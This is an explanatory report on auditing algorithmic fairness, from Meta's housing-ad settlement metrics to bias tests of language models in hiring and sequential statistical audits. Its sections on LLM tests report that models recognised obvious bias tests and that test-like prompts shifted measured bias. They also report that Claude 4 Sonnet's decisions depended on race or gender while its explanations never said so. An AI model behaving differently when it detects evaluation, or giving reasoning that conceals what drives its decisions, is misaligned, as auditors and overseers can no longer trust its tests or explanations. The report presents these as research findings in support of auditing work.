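Imana and colleagues found three ways in which Meta could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

The targets are based on impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender gets half the impressions. If the eligible ratio is also 50% for each gender, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women saw the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached.

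An ad with 1,000 impressions also counts as much toward coverage as one with a million, so Meta could comply while leaving its largest ads uncorrected. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers examined 32,867 political ads on Meta with 1.3 billion impressions. The target for race allows 19% of the larger ads to exceed the 10% limit, and the largest 19% of the political ads accounted for 79% of all impressions in the sample. The researchers suggest setting separate targets for ads of different sizes.

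There is no evidence that Meta exempts large ads. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage for gender at the 10% limit was 95.1% for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 93.7% when smaller ads were included. Meta says that small ads are harder to correct because they give the system fewer chances to adjust. But Guidehouse's figures don't show the coverage for the very largest ads.

The third weakness is levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-served group less. Suppose an ad reaches 500 men and 300 women, each of whom sees it once, and the eligible ratio is 50% for each gender. The variance is 12.5%. If the system reduces the number of men to 300, the variance falls to zero, but 200 fewer men see the ad and no more women do. If the advertiser still spends the same amount, each person reached costs a third more. The same zero variance can result from reaching 400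 or 500 of each gender, so the measure can't be used to tell these outcomes from levelling down.

This happened with the hair-product ad. In four of its six pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. Imana and colleagues recommend requiring that an ad's total impressions don't fall.

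### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad under Meta's system. In 36 comparisons, the split campaigns usually reached more Black, white, male and female users.

Fairness therefore doesn't require the higher cost of Meta's system. But splitting the budget equally doesn't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. Housing advertisers also can't split their budgets this way themselves, since Meta doesn't let them target people by race or gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could do it for them, using the estimates of race it already makes.

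Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting in a real campaign on Google, where a state agency was advertising help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but its ads had appeared disproportionately to men. An ordinary split would have excluded everyone whose gender Google can't infer, because Google doesn't let advertisers target these people. Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that included them, and it reduced the disparity. It cost less than targeting only people whose gender Google could infer, but more than ignoring gender.

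### The end of court oversight

The U.S. Department of Justice concluded in a January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, that the system would substantially reduce variance in housing ads. The department also stressed that a court was overseeing Meta's ad targeting and delivery for the first time, and hoped that other companies would follow Meta's example. Writing for Meta in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) argued that the company couldn't wait for experts to agree on a definition of fairness while unequal access to housing, jobs and credit continued.

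The tests by Imana and colleagues support the department's prediction about variance. Meta's argument justifies starting with an imperfect measure, but not keeping one that allows levelling down.

The oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, and probably did, since there is no public report that the court extended it or ended it early. The Clearinghouse's record of the case, last updated in November 2025, shows no filings after January 2023. The department's page, last updated in January 2025, lists no review of ads that ran after August 2024, so it includes no check of the last 22 months of the oversight period.

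Meta may still use the system voluntarily, and a 2026 paper by Corpus and Koenecke described it as operating. Outsiders could repeat the paired campaigns, at $40 a pair, to find out whether it still reduces variance.

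## Repeated tests of language models that judge people

Meta's ad system does one task, so the settlement could set a numerical target for it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can screen job applicants, assess loan requests or draft emails, and its developer doesn't know in advance who will use it or for what. Researchers can send such a model thousands of invented cases at little cost, but each test covers only one task, one way of asking and one version of the model.

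### Why the classical guarantees are hard to state

To check equalized odds, someone has to specify the decision, the population and the correct outcomes. A general-purpose language model comes with none of these. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, go through the established fairness frameworks and argue that none of them can make such a model fair in general:

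- Developers can't remove sensitive information from the training data, because ordinary text is full of it. If a story explains that Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, deleting her origin also deletes the explanation. Models can also guess an author's age, gender and location from other clues.
- Group criteria need a target population, because error rates that are equal in one place may differ in another.
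- Individual fairness needs a measure of how similar two people are, and the right measure depends on the task.
- A lender may have to ignore a person's gender, while a doctor may need to know it. Removing the information for one use can damage the other.
- Fair components can form an unfair system, as Dwork and Ilvento proved, and products often combine several models.

The paper's title recalls the impossibility theorem for classifiers, but Anthis and colleagues state that they did not develop their argument into a mathematical proof. They add that new frameworks might avoid the problems, and they recommend evaluating models in specific contexts.

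Other researchers have avoided the argument, without answering it directly, by specifying the task. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) constructs screening tasks with known correct answers, so an auditor can measure accuracy and fairness together. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes a post-processing framework that guarantees fairness across many groups at once and how it is used with language models.

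The argument therefore counts against certifying a model as fair in general, but not against guaranteeing fairness for one use of it. An employer that uses one prompt to screen applicants for one job has a defined task and population. In principle, Hardt and colleagues' correction also works for a language model's yes-or-no answers. The usual assumptions must still hold, including that the outcome labels are reliable and the model doesn't change.

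### What a name swap shows

Most tests of language models use pairs, so they don't need outcome labels. The researcher writes two applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, then compares the model's decisions. Economists had long tested employers this way.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Both candidates got the same decision in the remaining pairs, so the rate of advancement was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names (510 of 24,024).

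None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The gender gap also reversed. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

An average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.0 points, but its two decisions differed in 15% of pairs. About 60% of these differences favoured the Black-named candidate. If they had split evenly, the gap would have been zero. Some of the changes may be random, because language models can give different answers to the same question even at settings meant to prevent this.

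Researchers can estimate this randomness by repeating identical requests. But Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, show that it is a mistake to compare the spread between six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. By chance alone, the highest and lowest of six averages differ by about 2.25 times as much as two averages do, so the comparison makes an unbiased model look biased.

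If swapping names never changes a model's decisions, the names don't affect them under the tested conditions, but the model may still treat real groups unequally. Suppose a model ignores names and recommends 60% of graduates from famous universities and 20% of other applicants. If half of group A but only a quarter of group B attended such universities, the model recommends 40% of A and 30% of B. Its impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, even though it passes every name-swap test. Name swaps also don't measure whether the recommended applicants would do the job well.

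A model can give two groups the same average score and still treat their members differently. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) found little average discrimination against minorities in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, but the model gave the same qualifications different weight in different groups. For example, a certificate might raise scores from 60 to 80 in one group and from 65 to 75 in another. If half of each group has the certificate, both averages are 70, but certificate holders in the second group score 5 points lower than those in the first.

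Results also depend on how a test signals a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues such as explicit labels and dialect. Responses were more alike for different groups signalled by the same cue than for the same group signalled by different cues. A test that finds no difference with names therefore doesn't rule one out with dialect. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that if a language model writes both versions of a résumé, it may change how qualified the candidate seems as well as the group signal.

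### How the question affects the verdict

In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test about charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent five models 40,726 requests, each asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking.

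The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. On a scale from 1 to 5, Black-named job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white-named ones, about half the advantage in the aid study. An extended hiring test ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the published one, but the lending and triage tests were too imprecise to rule one out.

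Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions in the ranking, about as much as the largest demographic effect in the study. An auditor who always lists the same group first could therefore mistake this advantage for bias toward that group.

Tests with an obvious purpose were uninformative. When four applications differed only in the name, the models always ranked them as equal, and when asked what the request was for, they usually called it a fairness or bias test. But they also ranked applications as equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that mixed candidates of different quality, where only 2% of answers mentioned, unprompted, that the models were being tested.

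Gao and Kreiss (2025) found in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* that prompts resembling a gender-bias test change the measured bias. A good result on such a prompt may therefore not apply to ordinary use.

### Adding realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model can pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. They asked models whether to interview candidates and gave them four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

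They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Even with the same instructions against bias, there were gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. With details about Meta, the racial gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were between 6 and 9 points.

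The effect was hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Removing language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so this language can't be the main cause.

Reading the models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision depended on the candidate's race or gender for 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Leaving out names also didn't remove the bias, since models favoured candidates affiliated with historically Black colleges.

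The fix that worked changed the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on texts about people from two groups and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They used the difference between the averages to define a direction associated with race or gender.
3. Whenever the model processed an application, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along this direction.

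For example, if the average position is 2 for one group and 4 for the other, every applicant gets a 3. The method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send requests to a provider's model can't use it.

Gao and colleagues found much smaller gaps than these, although their prompts also included a real company's name and location. The two studies used different models and differed in other details, so comparing them can't show what caused the difference. Karvonen and Marks' prompts were less realistic than their paper's title suggests, because they typically lacked detailed job descriptions. Their experiments show that added context can create a large bias, but not how often it does so in practice.

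### Where benchmarks and behaviour agree

Developers often report results on bias benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, instead of testing their models' decisions. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared seven models' results on three benchmarks for gender stereotypes with their results on three writing tasks, including bedtime stories. The model that looked least biased on the benchmarks was also the least biased on the writing tasks only as often as chance would predict.

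One reason is that a benchmark may measure something other than what it is meant to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. A question in BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, might state only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then ask who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy were more closely related to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

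Scores also depend on the setting. In *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), all 13 models gave more stereotyped answers when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030. For some models, changing the intended audience moved the score by 13 percentage points.

A model can also associate surnames with social status without letting that association affect its decisions much. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, X (2026) asked eight models to guess people's social status from Chilean surnames, then had them score applications that were identical except for the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, but its application scores hardly differed between the two groups. Across the models, the correlation between the two effects was 0.20, statistically indistinguishable from zero, though eight models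 are too few to rule out a stronger relationship.

The results agree better on the direction of bias in hiring tests. In newer models, the significant gaps that Gao and colleagues found favoured Black and female candidates, and so did the gaps that Karvonen and Marks produced with richer prompts. The answer format may matter less than other details, since Vohra and Ravikiran got similar results when models recorded their decisions through software commands instead of text.

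All these comparisons use simulated tasks, so they can't show whether a benchmark predicts what happens to real applicants. Tests about applicants also miss bias that depends on who is asking, such as giving some users worse advice. According to *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), large collections of real conversations lack users' demographic details, and collecting those details would raise privacy concerns.

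### When the model changes after the audit

The results of even a well-designed test apply only to the model tested. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which found small name-related biases in a recruitment model, recommends repeating such tests after every update. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured what can change between tests.

The study asked models to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. Facchini submitted each of 216 founder profiles 25 times, making 5,400 requests per model and pitch. He tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then six again in October 2026 with five additional pitches. The tests totalled 248,400 requests to models from five providers.

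The main measure was the extra money for founders from elite universities such as Harvard. Facchini uses this premium because it is large enough to track, and does not claim that it is unfair. The premium appeared for every model in every round, and in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last round.

The size of the premium was less stable. Only one model from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Its premium had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how much the amounts vary). A premium of 0.30 standard deviations for founders with French names had disappeared.

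The nine effects that Facchini measured had changed significantly when tested together (p = 0.005). No single change was significant after correction for multiple tests if the analysis allowed for differences between individual names. Five weeks later the elite premium was 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain its fall. The preference for female founders changed no more over a year than over five weeks.

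The cause is unknown. The prompts were identical, but OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect answers. The 2025 records also don't show which model responded.

The successors differed more from the models they replaced:

| Provider | Elite premium, original | In standard deviations | Elite premium, successor | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
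| OpenAI | €12,966 | 0.37 | €24,987 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | 0.42 | €21,051 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | 0.24 | €75,055 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | 0.23 | €19,691 | 0.51 |

Facchini tested both OpenAI models on the same day, but tested the two models in each of the other pairs a year apart. The overall pattern of effects differed significantly in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after the strictest correction. The direction of a change can also depend on the unit. Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the successor's amounts varied much less.

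DeepSeek's premium for elite graduates also shifted from how much money founders received toward whether they were funded at all. The original model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the premium fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who looked only at them would have reported an improvement.

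The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once, so this could be unusual variation between runs rather than a lasting change.

Customers may get little warning. These are the notice periods for retiring generally available models:

| Provider or host | Stated notice | What happened to the tested model |
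|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date published |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |

None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8, and announced this in its online change log. By contrast, New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year.

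Facchini recommends that organisations request a fixed version where one exists, record which model answered each request, and repeat the audit when a provider announces a replacement. These steps catch announced changes but could miss one like GPT-4.1's, which occurred under a fixed version name. Detecting changes like this requires continuous monitoring. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers avoids the problem because it decides when the model changes.

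## Audits with stated error rates

Repeating an audit helps only if the auditor can tell a real difference from chance, and a gap or ratio alone doesn't make this possible. Suppose a model selects 50% of group A and 42% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.84 and passes the four-fifths rule. How much these figures reveal about future applicants depends on the number of people behind them:

| People in each group | 95% interval for the difference | 95% interval for the impact ratio |
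|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 to 22 points | 0.62 to 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 4 to 12 points | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 7 to 9 points | 0.81 to 0.87 |

Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples. With 100 people in each group, the model could plausibly favour A by 22 points or B by 6. With 1,000, it almost certainly favours A, but the true ratio could still be below 0.8. Ruling that out would take about 3,850 people in each group.

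If the audit covers every decision an employer made last year, the ratio of 0.84 is exact for that year. The interval still matters for predicting how the same model will treat future applicants.

### How many people an audit needs

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to choose a sample large enough to have a high probability of detecting unfairness that exists. This probability is called power. In the example, where the model favours A by 8 points, a test with 100 people in each group and a 5% chance of a false alarm has a power of only 21%, so about four in five such audits would find no significant difference. A power of 80% requires about 600 people in each group.

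The smallest group largely determines the audit's precision, as in the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues. If only 50 people from group B apply, the margin of error is 13.7 points even with a million applicants from A. Comparing true positive rates requires more applicants because only the qualified ones count. If 20% of each group is qualified, the auditor needs five times as many.

Testing many groups makes the problem worse. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, a fair model has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The auditor can reduce this chance by testing each comparison at the 0.5% level, but then needs about 1,030 people in each group instead of 600 to keep the same power. The correction in the pymetrics study was less strict because it allowed a small share of false alarms.

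### Betting against the model

All these calculations assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. But a system in use produces new decisions every day, and an auditor who finds strong evidence of unfairness will want to stop early. If the auditor repeats an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

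Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. In each round, the auditor draws one person at random from each group, and the stake changes as follows:

new stake = old stake × (1 + b × (A's decision − B's decision))

A decision counts as 1 if the model selects the person and 0 if it doesn't. The number b is the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the decisions. Here are four rounds with a bet of 0.2 that the model favours A:

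| Round | Person from A | Person from B | Multiplier | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Selected | Selected | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Rejected | Selected | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Selected | Rejected | 1.2 | 1.15 |

If the selection rates are equal, gains and losses balance on average. If the model favours A, the stake tends to grow. The auditor doesn't need to know the direction beforehand, because a negative bet wins when the model favours B. In Chugg and colleagues' method, the auditor starts with a bet of zero, adjusts it after each round based on the earlier results, and never risks more than half the stake.

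When the stake reaches 20, the auditor rejects the claim that the model is fair. No betting strategy can make money on average in a fair game, so across many audits of fair models the average stake stays at 1, whenever the auditors stop. If every auditor stopped on reaching 20 and more than 5% of them got there, their stakes alone would push the average above 1. The chance that a fair model's stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, covers all rounds at once, so the auditor can check the stake after every decision and stop at any time.

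Larger gaps take less data to detect. An auditor who knew the best bet in advance would need about 73 pairs of people on average if the selection rates were 50% and 30%, and about 470 if they were 50% and 42%. Real auditors need more because they have to learn how to bet from the data. Chugg and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average number, but with all the proof's constants included, it is about 166,000 pairs for the 8-point gap. The bound is more useful for showing that halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

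In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting method usually detected unfairness sooner than an ordinary test that halved its significance level for each new batch to correct for repeated testing. Without that correction, the ordinary test was occasionally faster than the betting method, but it produced far too many false alarms.

If the audit has to end before the stake reaches 20, the auditor may draw a random number between 0 and 1, once only, and reject fairness if the stake is at least 20 times that number. With a stake of 8, the auditor would have a 40% chance of rejecting fairness. This keeps the false alarm rate within 5%, but a company could reasonably object to a verdict that depends on a random draw.

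An auditor can also allow a small gap, such as 5 points. The gambler then splits the stake between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and wins only if the gap exceeds 5 points. An 8-point gap takes roughly seven times as long to detect as it would with no tolerance, because only the 3 points above the tolerance count.

With betting, the auditor doesn't need to fix the sample size in advance, and the model and the population may change during the audit. In one experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 rounds, and the test still detected the unfairness without exceeding its false alarm limit. The test is therefore suitable for catching unannounced changes like the one Facchini found in GPT-4.1. But a rejection shows only that the model has been unfair at some point, not that it still is, and the test can miss a gap that soon closes. A stake that stays below 20 doesn't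 prove that the model is fair, because the auditor may have too little data.

### When the auditor sees only decisions

Each round uses queries, and a company may limit how many an outside auditor can send. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured how many queries an auditor needs with different kinds of access. Some auditors see only the model's decisions, while others also see its probability scores or its logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.

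Their test can clear a model as well as reject it. After each query, the auditor compares the best-fitting pair of rates with a gap of at most 5 points to the best-fitting pair with a larger gap. The auditor reports a violation if the data are at least 16 times as likely under the larger-gap pair, and compliance if they are at least 4.75 times as likely under the smaller-gap pair. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test data run out, the result is inconclusive.

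They ran the test 20 times on each of several models that predict income. These are the average numbers of queries for one type of model, with the typical result:

| Data and criterion | Actual gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census data, selection rates | 9.2 points | 2,349 (violation) | 2,157 (violation) | 708 (violation) |
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 points | 191 (violation) | 94 (violation) | 77 (violation) |
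| California census data, true positive rates | 2.0 points | 2,711 (compliance) | 1,060 (compliance) | 3,329 (inconclusive) |
| Adult, true positive rates | 7.5 points | 2,751 (inconclusive) | 2,757 (inconclusive) | 2,512 (inconclusive) |

Access to logits reduced the number of queries by more than half for selection rates, but it didn't help with true positive rates. Only the test on decisions measures the actual criterion, because the tests with scores and logits compare the groups' averages instead of the model's decisions. Lohaus and colleagues showed for training that groups with equal average scores can have very unequal selection rates.

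Stopping early made the test less likely to detect a gap close to the tolerance. Using only the model's decisions, it detected the 7.5-point gap in 20% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest. An ordinary test with 3,362 queries was right every time, but this was inevitable because those queries covered everyone in the data that defined the correct answer. The choice of fairness criterion mattered even more than the audit method. On the Adult data, a model trained for demographic parity with Agarwal and colleagues' method had a gap of 0.4 points in selection rates but 32 points in true positive rates.

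This test doesn't require access to the model's internals or a fixed sample size. Unlike the betting approach, it has no proven limit on its error rates, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat the stopping thresholds as practical choices. The verdicts apply only to the pool of people from which they drew the queries.

Auditors can also use fewer queries by choosing them more carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) introduces a method that selects queries actively instead of at random. In two case studies with language models, it needed substantially fewer queries than three other sampling methods.

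### Many groups at once

Chugg and colleagues extend betting to several groups by playing several games and requiring the stake to grow larger. With five groups, the gambler compares the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on, and the stake must reach 80 in one of the four games. Detecting a difference can be slow if the rates change gradually from one group to the next. If the selection rates are 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, the largest gap is 20 points, but each game compares groups only 5 points apart.

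Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, studied better ways to combine evidence from many streams of data, such as different patient groups or hospitals. The gambler plays a separate game on each stream, betting that the model's average error there isn't zero. With ten streams and a 1% limit on false alarms, the auditor could reject if:

- the highest stake reaches 1,000
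- the average stake reaches 100
- the product of all the stakes reaches 100
- the average of the previous two quantities reaches 100, which Bharti and colleagues call the balanced test.

Here is how the rules work in two invented cases:

| Stakes | Highest | Average | Product | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten streams at 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,024 (rejects) | 513 (rejects) |
| One at 2,000, nine at 0.5 | 2,000 (rejects) | 200 (rejects) | 4 | 102 (rejects) |

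The product detects weak evidence that is spread over many streams, while the highest stake and the average detect strong evidence in one stream. The balanced test detects both, and Bharti and colleagues prove that its average waiting time is close to that of the better of the two.

Their simulations used 250 streams, with one observation from every stream at each step. When 30% of the streams were biased, all four tests needed about 140 to 200 steps, or 35,000 to 50,000 observations, to detect bias. When 75% were biased, the product and balanced tests needed at most about 50 steps, or 12,500 observations. When only a few were biased, the product test often failed to detect anything within 1,000 steps, but the balanced test was almost as fast as the fastest test.

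They also audited a medical model on ten types of images. It overestimated the probability of disease by 31 points on brain CT scans and underestimated it by 30 points on Covid-19 CT scans. In eight of the ten types, the average error was at least 5 points. But the ten errors average only 0.5 points, so an auditor who pooled equal numbers of each type would have found almost nothing wrong.

The combined tests let an auditor watch many groups without knowing in advance how many are affected. But a rejection shows only that at least one stream has a problem, not which one. Bharti and colleagues also assume that the data in each stream are independent draws from a population that doesn't change.

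The product also requires the streams to be independent. Suppose two streams always give the same result, and the gambler has an equal chance of winning or losing half the stake. The product becomes either 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its average is 1.25, so it tends to grow even though nothing is wrong. Streams can become dependent if an auditor compares several minority groups with the same white applicants. The balanced test has the same weakness because it includes the product.

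### A bound for every classifier built on the data

The tests above examine one model. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) covers the case of a company that supplies data to others and can't control which models they build. Like the method for fair representations mentioned with the Seldonian tests, FARE aims to guarantee that no model built on the data can be very unfair. But it calculates the most unfair use of the data rather than training an adversary to look for an unfair one.

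This is possible because FARE sorts people into a limited number of cells with a decision tree, a series of simple questions about their features. Everyone in a cell gets the same representation, so a classifier that sees only the representation must treat them all alike. Suppose there are three cells:

| Cell | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
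| 3 | 20% | 40% |

The most unfair classifier selects everyone in cell 1 and nobody else. It selects 50% of A and 30% of B, which gives the largest possible gap, 20 points.

In practice, the company knows these shares only from a sample. It therefore calculates confidence limits for the size of each group, the mix of groups in each cell and the size of each cell. Combining these limits gives a certificate that holds with 95% probability. More cells preserve more information for predictions, but they leave fewer people in each cell and loosen the bound.

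Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on health insurance records, comparing people under and over 60. A classifier built on one representation had a measured gap of 26.2 points, and the certified upper bound was 39.1 points. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first, but all stayed below 39.1 points.

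The certificates were less informative when *FARE* used representations from the same health data for five other prediction tasks. For the most accurate classifiers with measured gaps of at most 20 points, the certificates ranged from 48 to 73 points. When the limit was 5 points, three certificates were 12 points and the other two were 43 and 57.

The calculation can still be correct, because the measured gap is for one classifier trained to be accurate, while the certificate also covers classifiers designed to discriminate. A company that only wants to know about its own classifier would get a much tighter bound by testing it directly on new data.

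FARE makes no assumption about the type of classifier or the distribution of the data, but it requires correct group labels and a random sample from the population on which people will use the classifiers. The certificate also fails if a user adds other information. For example, a lender could combine the cells with applicants' postcodes and treat people in the same cell differently. The 95% applies to one representation, so a company that creates many and publishes the one with the lowest certificate has a higher chance of error, as with repeated Seldonian tests.

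### What a larger sample can't correct

All these error rates apply to the population from which the auditor draws the sample. Suppose a model favours men by 2 points among applicants under 40 and by 15 points among older ones. If 90% of the audit sample is under 40, with the same age mix for men and women, the expected gap is 3.3 points. If only half of the real applicants are under 40, again with the same age mix for men and women, the real gap is 8.5 points. More queries from the same population would make the estimate more precise, but it would stay near 3.3 points. If the limit is 5 points, the model would probably pass the audit and still exceed the limit in use.

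Chugg and colleagues reweight unrepresentative samples to match the population. The bets must then be smaller, because one person with a large weight could otherwise wipe out the stake. If the largest weight is 5, the method scales the bets down to a tenth, and the bound on the waiting time grows more than 100-fold. When they sampled insurance customers unevenly by region, their test took longer than with a uniform sample but still kept false alarms within the limit.

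This correction removes the need for a uniform sample, but the auditor must know how likely each kind of person was to be sampled and how common that kind is in the population, or at least how wrong the estimates could be. Weighting also can't account for people who had no chance of being sampled. Worst-case bounds like those of Ehyaei and colleagues can cover some remaining differences, but only up to a limit the auditor must choose.

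*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors work together. Each sends queries about the people it knows best and shares only group totals with the others. Together, the queries cover more of the population and divide the work among the auditors. But the combined audit still misses anyone whom all the auditors overlook. The totals also need to be weighted if an auditor that covers few of the affected people sends most of the queries.

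### When to act on a gap

Even an accurate estimate of a fairness gap doesn't settle what an organisation should do about it. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, August 2026) proposes a rule for recommending whether to correct the model, monitor it, collect more data, or do nothing. The rule uses the size of the gap, the probability that the gap exceeds a threshold for action, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. How much evidence it requires depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting.

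In the example at the start of this section, suppose the threshold is 5 points and the auditor initially considers all gaps equally likely. With 100 people per group, the probability that the true gap exceeds the threshold is about 70%, and the interval is 28 points wide. With 1,000 per group, the probability is 91% and the interval is 9 points wide. The smaller audit would be a reason to collect more data, while the larger one could justify correcting the model.

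Fan and Wang compared their rule with simpler ones in simulations, where they knew the true gaps. The cost counts missed bias more heavily than false alarms:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the measured gap | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Act on the confidence interval | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Act on a practical threshold | 29.4% | 30.1% | 1.395 |
| Always act | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
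| Combined rule | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

Compared with acting on the measured gap, the combined rule reduced false alarms by about 90% but the average cost by only 19%. This is probably because the rule often postpones the decision, which avoids both kinds of error but has its own cost. The error rates also warrant some caution, because a rule that always acts shouldn't miss any bias.

Fan and Wang then applied the combined rule to 38 audits of benchmark data. Acting on the measured gap would have meant correcting the model in 32 of them. The rule recommended correction in only 8 of those 32, collecting more data in 20 and monitoring in 4. Nobody knows which recommendations were right, since benchmark data don't show whether an intervention would have helped.

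The rule does not assume that every measured gap deserves the same response, but it doesn't check whether the sample is representative or the recorded outcomes are accurate. Fan and Wang have not proved any limit on its errors for a given sample size or tested it on systems in use.

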